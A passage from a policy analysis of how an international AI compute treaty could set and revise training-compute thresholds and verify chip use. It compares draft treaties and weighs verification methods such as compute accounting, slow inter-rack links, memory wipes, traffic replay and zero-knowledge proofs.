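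Studies of newer models suggest faster progress. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a factor of 16 to 60 per year, based on models from 2023 to 2025. It measures how quickly the computing power needed to reproduce an existing capability falls, and it includes improvements made after the main training run. One commenter found a factor of 16 to 26 plausible for the cost of reaching a given test score, but thought that it overstated the progress in algorithms. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports direct estimates ranging from a factor of 2 to 400 per year, with a median of about ten, and calls the method quite unreliable.

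| Yearly gain | What a run of 10²⁴ FLOP is worth after two years, in today's terms | Threshold that would keep capability constant for two years | Years until a run of 10²⁴ FLOP matches today's 5 × 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²³ | 9.0 |
| 3 | 9 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²³ | 5.7 |
| 6 | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²² | 3.5 |
| 10 | 10²⁶ | 10²² | 2.7 |
| 16 | 2.6 × 10²⁶ | 3.9 × 10²¹ | 2.2 |
| 60 | 3.6 × 10²⁷ | 2.8 × 10²⁰ | 1.5 |

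Staging by training run stops working at the bottom of the table, because a single H100 can perform 2.8 × 10²⁰ operations in just over three days and no inspectorate could watch every H100. If the true rate is near three, a treaty has several years before this problem arises.

All these estimates come from an industry that was growing fast, so the rate under a treaty could differ. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations that help large runs much more than small ones: the transformer model design and a better balance between model size and the amount of data. If that is right, a treaty that kept runs small would also slow algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of the gain may come from better data. Developers can prepare data on ordinary computers,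 so limits on AI chips would do less to slow this kind of progress. MIRI's draft tries to cover it by allowing only approved methods of preparing data in supervised runs.

The catch-up rate seems more relevant to a treaty that caps capability below the current frontier, because the models it is meant to stop people from reproducing already exist and a developer can train on their answers. That is a reason to plan for a gain above three, but there is too little evidence for the figure of 60 to write it into a treaty.

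Progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone reduced the computing power needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress in one step. An inspectorate that reviewed the threshold once a year might learn of such a discovery many months after developers started using it.

Drift also shortens breakout time, even if the violator gets no more chips. A project with 10,000 hidden H100s that started a run of 10²⁷ FLOP now would finish in 3.2 years. If algorithms improve threefold each year, it would finish sooner by waiting about 14 months and then completing an equally effective run in 11, for a total of just over two years. If they improve tenfold each year, the total falls to about 16 months. This assumes that the project obtains new algorithms as they appear, as it could from Plan A's public archive. Verifiers who calculated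 three years' warning from the number of chips alone would overestimate how long they had.

### Earlier proposals for a global cap

The thresholds in earlier proposals were also expected to need revision. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) sets out a draft treaty with two thresholds. Above a "moratorium threshold" of 10²⁴ FLOP, states would ban the development and use of AI systems. Above a "danger threshold" of 10²¹ FLOP, developers would have to follow safety rules, which might include outside audits and forecasts of dangerous capabilities.

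The parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the limits, which Miotti expected to fall as algorithms improved. An international agency could also adjust the limits, and could lift the moratorium if it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. But the draft commits states only to negotiate in good faith over creating the agency. Until those talks succeeded, states would report their own large concentrations of chips, and outside evaluators would have no agreed right to enter the sites. As in MIRI's draft, the limits would come before most of the checks, but this draft sets no timetable for the checks.

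The effect of a compute limit also depends on which operations the treaty counts. Miotti's draft counts only 32-bit operations, but developers mostly train large models in 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic, so a literal reading would leave most of a modern training run uncounted. MIRI's draft counts either the equivalent number of 16-bit operations or the total in the format used, whichever is higher.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) compares the amount of training compute at which regulation would begin in several proposals. The thresholds range from 10²¹ FLOP in Miotti's proposal to 10²⁵ in one from PauseAI, a campaign group. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, they would take more than eight years to make up that 10,000-fold difference. Government rules have tended to start higher. The European Union's AI Act singles out models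 above 10²⁵ FLOP, and an American executive order, since revoked, required reports on models above 10²⁶.

Several of these proposals have further stages. The *Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation*, a draft by Tolga Bilge, would allow runs above 10²³ FLOP only in a joint international laboratory and prohibit anyone from exceeding 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Such a laboratory would make checking simpler, since any large run elsewhere would be a violation and inspectors would not have to judge its purpose, but it would not help them find hidden chips.

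Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty instead. Above a compute threshold, developers would have to pass audits of their models, security and management, and a network of national AI safety institutes could order a pause if the risks were unacceptable. The exact threshold matters less in this design because crossing it triggers an audit rather than an automatic ban. The treaty would depend more on the audits, however, and Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that auditors cannot yet certify that a model is safe.

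### Starting strict or starting loose

If the parties start with a strict limit and relax it later, their likely mistake is to forbid harmless models. Developers and chip owners lose business, mostly in the United States, and patients or scientists may wait longer for useful tools. The parties can correct the mistake by raising the limit, but they can't recover the lost time. The greater danger is that a government that thinks the limit absurd will cheat or leave the treaty before the parties relax it.

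Starting with a loose limit and tightening it later risks letting a dangerous training run go ahead. The naval powers that signed the Washington Treaty in 1922 agreed to scrap dozens of battleships and other large warships, but lowering a compute limit can't bring back a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. The harm from such a model would fall on everyone, including countries that had no say in the limit. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely may still give more weight to the certain losses from a strict limit.

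Limits also become harder to tighten over time. Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of one Anthropic and Amazon data centre at $35 billion. A company that invests on this scale under a loose limit will lobby hard against a lower one. The Threshold Test Ban offers some evidence of this, since the parties never lowered its 150-kiloton limit even though they had described it in 1974 as a step towards ending all tests. The percentage deadlines did become stricter on schedule, at least on paper, because negotiators had fixed every stage in the original text.

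When the parties disagree about the next stage, the voting rule decides the outcome. In MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body can change a threshold immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it, and either the United States or China can block approval. A veto therefore keeps the limit at its starting level, whether that was strict or loose. Even an unchanged limit weakens as algorithms improve, so a country that wants more freedom can gain it by blocking every change.

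The parties could make the threshold fall automatically unless both vote to stop it. Suppose it starts at 10²⁴ FLOP and falls threefold each year. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, after two years the limit will allow what takes 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP today, which is 11 times more than intended, whereas a fixed limit would allow 100 times more. If algorithms improve only twofold a year, the falling limit will allow less than half as much as intended. The second error is easier to correct, because developers will complain about it at once.

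An automatic schedule should depend partly on measured progress. MIRI's draft provides for inspectors to monitor medium-sized runs, partly to detect better algorithms. The technical body could also train a model of a fixed size every few months with the best approved methods and test what it can do. Scholefield and colleagues mention a suggestion that regulators revise thresholds "every couple of months". If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the effective compute allowed under a fixed limit grows by about 20 per cent in two months, which hardly matters. It would double in the same period if efficiency rose sixtyfold each year, and yearly meetings would then be far too slow to adjust the limit.

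Relaxing a limit calls for a different trigger, which could be a trial that the parties agree on in advance, such as detecting nine out of ten disguised training runs at a test site with fewer than one false alarm in a hundred. If the equipment passed, owners could switch idle chips back on at every site that installed it. A trial is better than a fixed date, because the checks may not be ready when the date arrives, and better than a vote, which leaves each party free to invent new objections. A country might still try to make the trial fail, but it would then have to keep its own chips switched off too.

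## How far chip use can be verified with today's hardware

Nobody has yet built a complete system that could undergo such a trial. Inspectors could begin a few checks on chip use as soon as a host let them in. Other checks need new devices in existing data centres, and the strongest need new chips or cryptography that takes much less computation. The order in which checks become available matters to chip owners, because MIRI's draft would require them to switch off any chips that inspectors could not check.

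Checks on monitored chips need only slow forbidden training to about what a country could do on its hidden chips. Suppose a country has 1 million monitored chips and 1,000 hidden ones. If the checks make training on the monitored chips ten times slower, those chips could still do as much forbidden training as 100,000 unmonitored ones. With a thousandfold slowdown, they could do no more than the hidden chips, and stricter checks would gain little.

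### What inspectors could do in the first weeks

While counting chips, inspectors could also check them for tampering and install cameras. MIRI thinks they could do this almost immediately with current technology. Scher and Thiergart would point the cameras at the chips so that nobody could swap the chips or change their connections unobserved. Cameras don't show what the chips compute, but they still matter for checking use because an operator who could secretly plug in a second cable could bypass almost any other device.

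Staff are another early source of evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle establish compliance without the others. Three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. None needs new technology, and an insider could report a violation that no meter had detected. But the success of these methods depends on how many people a violator has to involve and how loyal those people are, which outsiders cannot measure.

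Power readings would reveal more if inspectors had a baseline. Scher and Thiergart propose giving an inspector brief access to the code to confirm that the chips are running a particular approved model and to record their power use. Monitors would investigate if later readings departed from that record. They think that without a baseline, a state could easily make training look like inference, for instance by accepting a 20 per cent loss of speed.

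An informal test in 2026 suggests that even a baseline might not be enough. A reader of Plan A asked an AI system to write a training program whose power use would follow a chosen shape, and the resulting power graph looked much like a reclining man. The test used a small network on a single chip, so it is weak evidence of how hard this would be across a whole data centre.

Power readings are better suited to checking totals. In compute accounting, the host declares all the work its chips did, and inspectors check whether it adds up to what the chips could have done in that time. A site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If each chip performs an effective 10¹⁵ operations a second, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 280,000 chip-hours, so a gap of less than 4 per cent in the month's account could hide such a run. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would occupy the whole site for more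 than three years. Accounts accurate to a few per cent could therefore be used to verify a high training threshold, but not the low one in MIRI's draft.

### Auditing how companies divide their computing power

The entries in such an account would come from companies' own usage logs. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 17 November 2026) sets out a detailed scheme for auditing these logs. The scheme is meant to verify a slowdown in which companies keep using their chips but devote fewer of them to making AI more capable.

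Each company would log every job with its chip-hours, the type of chip and the time. For research jobs, the log would also include the owner's name and references to the code and data. For inference jobs, it would include the model, the customer's account and the transcript, unless the company had agreed not to keep the transcript. Links between entries would let an auditor see which job had started which others and whether a model's answers were later used as training data.

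The company would then count its chips in a common unit and use AI and human reviewers to sort its jobs by whether they advance capabilities. In Dean and Larsen's example of a company under no restriction, 66 per cent of computing power goes to advancing capabilities, including 2 per cent that serves customers but feeds back into training. In their example of a slowdown, capabilities research takes 20 per cent and serving customers takes 51 per cent.

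The company would publish these shares, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify them. Each report would also describe about 30 projects the company had classed as harmless, chosen at random in proportion to the computing power they used. A mislabelled project that used 10 per cent of the computing power in that category would have about a 96 per cent chance of appearing in any one report. A project that used 1 per cent would have only a 26 per cent chance, but would almost certainly appear within a year.

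Dean and Larsen say this baseline is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would then have strong reasons to cheat. They argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent even then. Nobody has tested that figure on a company. If it means 6 per cent of a company's total computing power, a company with 1 million H100-equivalents could misreport 60,000 of them, enough to finish a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in a little over six months. That might be tolerable under a slowdown agreement, but it would be far too much under a ban.

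The scheme also depends on companies fearing the consequences of a false report. Dean and Larsen would start with the safety disclosures that California law requires and later move to financial filings or a regulation with serious penalties. This approach makes sense for the first aim of AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which is to hold American companies to American rules. It would work less well between rival states, because a government that wanted its companies to cheat would not punish them for false reports.

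Even accurate logs can hide a large run if a developer splits it into smaller jobs. Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, conclude that cloud providers could probably detect this, but a provider working for the suspected government might not want to. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that inspectors start with the jobs that use the most computing power. This would use scarce staff well, but splitting a job would move it down their list.

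### Slowing the traffic between racks

MIRI's draft allows slower connections between chips as an alternative to switching them off. Slower connections hinder training because the chips must keep exchanging corrections to the model, called gradients. Chips that answer questions are less affected because they send out mostly text. Scher and Thiergart would divide a data centre into pods of, for example, 128 chips. Chips in the same pod could communicate at full speed, but the links between pods would be too slow for gradients. Inspectors could confirm the arrangement by examining the cables and network equipment and installing cameras. They would not need access to code, so the host would reveal little beyond its wiring. Scher and Thiergart think this could be one of the most effective methods if governments need verification soon.

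Limiting each rack's data transfer to 10 megabytes a second may leave enough for text, but it would almost stop ordinary training, which needs to exchange a full set of corrections at every step. For a model with a trillion parameters, sending one set at one byte per correction would take about 28 hours.

Developers also have methods that let groups of chips train separately and exchange compressed updates only occasionally. A rough calculation based on a published model with 72 billion parameters suggests that the same limit would slow such a run only about tenfold, rather than a thousandfold. The true slowdown could be larger, because that model's developers used only 20 groups of chips and a frontier data centre would need thousands. Few public experiments have come near that scale, so negotiators could not yet rely on either figure.

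Slow links also don't stop a hidden project from using permitted inference to produce training data. Scher and Thiergart point out that a limit designed for text may rule out images and video. If the parties raised the limit to allow video services, they would also make training easier.

### Wiping the memory

Memory wipes could make slow links more effective. If the host regularly erased everything in a rack and reloaded only an approved model, the rack would keep no data or training progress from before the wipe. With daily wipes, a link running at 10 megabytes a second could deliver at most 864 gigabytes of outside data between wipes, nearly a full copy of the trillion-parameter model. Hourly wipes would reduce that to 36 gigabytes.

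The difficulty is proving that the host has erased everything. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes early tests of a method that requires no trust in the host's hardware. The verifier sends a short random key, from which the host's machine calculates enough data to fill its entire memory. The verifier then asks for the contents of randomly chosen locations and allows very little time for each answer. A host that had kept something else in one of those locations would have to recalculate the missing data. In Amodo Design's set-up, an answer must arrive within a thousandth of a second. Recalculating the data would take at least 65,536 steps, and the processor can do only about 41,000 in that time.

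Amodo Design first tried the method on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a bank card, and wiped an attached disk and more than 1,900 of its 2,000 megabytes of working memory. It then measured speeds on a server with Nvidia H200 chips. It used those speeds to estimate that wiping the working memory of one tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 system, which has many trays per rack, would take 43 minutes.

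Disks are the slowest part of a GB200 system to wipe. Amodo Design's test disk had an advertised speed of 4,000 megabytes a second, but averaged about 160 once its fast section was full. At that speed, overwriting the system's 15 terabytes of disk would take more than 24 hours. This estimate is an extrapolation, since nobody has wiped a GB200, and it assumes that the disks are written one after another. Amodo Design plans to test writing to them in parallel.

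One reader of the results inferred that a full wipe would still leave more than 100 terabytes in a rack, because disks contain spare capacity that ordinary writing does not reach. Amodo Design expects less than one gigabyte to escape the wipe once it has stripped the operating software to a minimum. The two figures probably count different things, and someone should resolve the difference before a treaty relies on wipes. Keeping disks outside the racks, under separate monitoring, would largely avoid both problems. A daily wipe of 43 minutes would then take up about 3 per cent of the chips' time.

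### Recording traffic and replaying a sample

To find out what the chips computed, which slow links and wipes don't show, inspectors could record the data going in and out and later repeat some of the work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a gateway between a data centre and the outside world. The gateway would calculate timestamped hashes of all the traffic, which are short codes that change if anyone alters the data. The host would keep the data, and the verifier would receive only the hashes. If the verifier later asked about some of the traffic, the host would have to produce data that matched the hash, along with the declared work that explained it.

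The verifier chooses what to check only after it has received the hashes, so the host cannot prepare honest records for the sample alone. But a gateway at the outer edge does not record traffic that stays inside the building. The June version, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, treats recorders on the internal network as an additional defence and leaves the search for secret transmitters to other methods. It also focuses on text services for outside customers and acknowledges that the quality of those services may suffer.

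In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya of MIRI combines such recorders with replay. A separate machine would rerun the declared model on a recorded question and compare the result with the recorded answer. If they differed, the host might have run another model or used the answer to carry other data. Cankaya argues that inspectors need records of individual jobs because totals, such as the shares that Dean and Larsen would publish, are too coarse to catch covert development. Replay would also make it possible to enforce rules on which models people may use and for what.

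Replaying everything would require a second data centre. Sampling is much cheaper, and the arithmetic is the same as for spot checks of a chip register. If inspectors replay a share *p* of all records, and *k* of the records are false, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

Suppose a site sets aside 1 per cent of its computing power for replay. If replay takes ten times as much work as the original, because it runs on different chips, inspectors can check 0.1 per cent of the records.

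| Share of records replayed | 100 false records | 1,000 false records | 10,000 false records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | More than 99.9% | More than 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% | More than 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

Replaying 0.1 per cent of the records would probably catch a cheat who had submitted 1,000 false ones, and a cheat who had submitted 3,000 would have only a 5 per cent chance of escaping. If the rules capped each record at 10¹⁸ FLOP, 3,000 false records could conceal at most 3 × 10²¹ FLOP of forbidden work, or 0.3 per cent of a run of 10²⁴ FLOP.

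Reuter and colleagues developed this idea of a cap in a 2026 paper on what they call compartmentalisation. The host first commits to a fixed copy of the model and its software. Anyone with that copy should then be able to reproduce any answer from a small amount of input and computation. A million tokens, the word fragments that language models process, take up only about 2 megabytes. Training on a trillion tokens would need about a million times as much input and would break the cap.

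A cheat could try to divide the training into small steps, but each step would start from a partly trained model that was not in the fixed copy. For Kimi K3, a large recent model, the data needed to continue training total 10 to 20 terabytes, at least five million times the 2 megabytes. One of the paper's authors concedes that a cheat could narrow this gap but thinks it would be hard to close. The method is attractive because inspectors would not have to read the code and judge whether it was training, but it still needs independent scrutiny.

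Replay also requires the same calculation to give the same answer twice. AI chips can add numbers in a slightly different order each time, and the small differences that result sometimes change a word. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* puts the mismatch in current prototypes at about 1 per cent and warns that a cheat could hide false answers within it. A commenter replied that the 1 per cent applies to the tokens within each answer, so an answer from a different model would stand out because far more of its tokens would not match. Checking whole answers would therefore make false ones much harder to hide.

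The mismatch may also be avoidable. A participant in the discussion of *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* reported that DeepSeek V4's inference software gives exactly repeatable results, and a sceptic conceded the point. The American company Thinking Machines reports that making results repeatable reduces performance by about 5 per cent.

Some honest records will fail when inspectors replay them. If a site produces 10 million records a day, inspectors replay 0.1 per cent of them, and faults cause one honest record in 10,000 to fail, there will be about one false alarm a day. Cankaya warns that a treaty would collapse if the verifier treated every fault as a violation, but that a cheat could pass off violations as faults if the verifier excused every failure. The parties would need to agree on a series of further disclosures that ended with a finding of either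 error or malice.

### What replay equipment could leak

To replay a job, a machine needs the model, the software and the customer's question. The host will fear that a machine supplied by the verifier secretly sends these out, while the verifier will fear that one supplied by the host approves whatever it receives. Oxford Martin School proposes a neutral data centre that both sides would build and guard together, and where neither could read the other's data. Cankaya would instead keep the replay machine at the host's site, disconnected from outside networks. Both sides would make devices to calculate and compare the hashes, so a rigged device would give a different result from the others.

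Limiting the machine's output would protect some secrets much better than others. In separate work, Cankaya estimates that physical isolation could reduce hidden transmissions to a few kilobits a second for less than 1 per cent of the data centre's cost. At one kilobit a second, a trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter would take about 250 years to leak. Even compressed a hundredfold, it would take two and a half years.

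But a ten-kilobyte description of a new training method would leak in 80 seconds, and a customer's message in less time. These secrets need a tighter limit. If the machine could release only a pass or a fail for each replayed job, through a channel that the host controlled, it could send at most 1,000 bits from 1,000 jobs a day, and the same description would take 80 days to leak. The parties could slow the leak further by releasing only a daily total. The verifier would then learn less about each failure, but could ask for details under the agreed procedure.

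The problem is smaller where the parties have already disclosed the secrets. Under Plan A's preferred form of openness, the world could read the research software anyway, so the limit would mainly protect model weights and customers. Under the compartmentalisation method, the host could supply the replay machine, because the verifier would check only the size of each job and whether the hashes matched. This would remove most of the risk of leaks, but the verifier would no longer know which model was running or what it was doing.

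### Checks that need new chips or cheaper proofs

In principle, chips could report how they are being used. Some leading AI chips already offer "confidential computing", which shields data from the machine's operator and lets the chip prove which software is running. According to the Oxford Martin School, this could allow verification to start quickly for an important part of the world's computing power. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* proposes extending such features across a whole data centre and adding cameras that reveal tampering.

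The security features on existing chips protect companies from ordinary criminals, but a treaty needs stronger protection. Scher and Thiergart doubt that these chips could withstand a well-resourced state with physical access to them. The Chinese government would also have to trust Nvidia not to give an American data centre the secret keys that would make a false report look genuine. Inspecting the chip would not settle this, because any technique that could examine the full structure of an advanced chip would probably destroy it.

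Another possibility is to place a small, simple processor beside each AI chip and seal both in a case that disables the chip if anyone opens it. Engineers from both countries could design the processor together, and an international body could update the rules it applied. The processor could compare the chip's memory with the declared work, or block connections to other chips. Scher and Thiergart expected that one version would take less than two years to design and test and that owners could then fit it to existing chips, but there has been little public progress since.

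Zero-knowledge proofs, which confirm a result without revealing the private data behind it, would remove the need to trust any chip. In 2026, the reader of Plan A who tested power readings also timed such proofs and found that, on tiny models, proving one token took more than a million times as long as producing it. The proofs in these tests hid the models' weights but not their design.

The reader argued that sampling makes the computing overhead of these proofs tolerable, though most people consider them impractical for now. If proofs take a million times as much computing as the original work, a data centre that spends 0.1 per cent of its computing power on them can prove one token in every billion. The verifier would choose the tokens afterwards, so a host that falsified many billions would almost certainly be caught. It might get away with falsifying about one billion, or only a few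 gigabytes of text.

Specialists told a contributor to Plan A that proofs would take more computation than this, because a proof must also cover the earlier tokens in a conversation. In a typical case, that would multiply the computation by about 10,000, though the specialists expected solutions soon. The reader replied that the host could commit to its intermediate results and then prove a single step. But those results take up about 30 kilobytes for each token, so a billion false steps could carry 30 terabytes, or 30 copies of a trillion-parameter model. That is little data for ordinary training, which exchanges about one copy's worth of corrections at every step, but more than enough to smuggle out a finished model. Earlier proof systems have also contained errors that let people prove false statements unnoticed. The sampling argument is promising, but nobody has tested it on a large model.

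### How soon the checks could be ready

Three surveys give different impressions of readiness, partly because they ask for different things.

| | Oxford Martin School | Baker and colleagues | Scher and Thiergart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks that rely on people | Comparatively quick to set up | Could give some assurance with little preparation | Physical inspections possible at once |
| Devices added to existing data centres | Perhaps several months to build and deploy | No date; a cheat could probably evade them until research advances | Slow links need minor changes; processors beside chips need up to two years, then fitting |
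| New functions inside chips | Several years | No date; owners may have to replace chips | About three to five years |
| Main assumptions | Serious effort; training can spread across many small sites; rules cover secret military uses | A determined state is hiding violations that use thousands of chips for months | Strong political will; a well-resourced state is cheating |

The Oxford Martin School's estimate of "several months" covers only building and deploying devices outside the chips. It estimates that a whole system that could verify rules on data centres would take a few years, and it rates such rules as unverifiable if states adopted them today. The UN scientists sound more optimistic. They say that a verifier could check, among other things, how computing power is divided between training and inference "today or in the near future". A cooperative host could probably show this soon,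 but verifying it would be much harder if a state were determined to hide it.

Baker and colleagues' reluctance to give dates seems wise. They interviewed 18 experts and found a plausible solution to every obstacle they identified, but many of the technologies do not exist yet or have never faced a determined attacker. The three surveys are also not fully independent, since Scher also contributed to the Oxford report, and Miles Brundage, a specialist in AI verification, contributed to that report and to Baker and colleagues' paper.

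Cankaya's design goal is a system that takes weeks or months to deploy and costs less than 10 per cent of the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1 per cent. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* guesses that slow links, replay and similar measures would take about a year to put in place. That would be faster than CargoScan, which took 22 months at one factory gate, although the need for many identical devices might attract more money and engineers.

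Another guess in the essay is that developers would need at least one more year to find ways around the measures, if they could at all. Governments might then have two years in total to develop more robust functions inside the chips. Both guesses assume that AI is not yet greatly speeding up research. If governments agree to a treaty because AI has started to do so, developers may need much less than a year to find ways around the measures.
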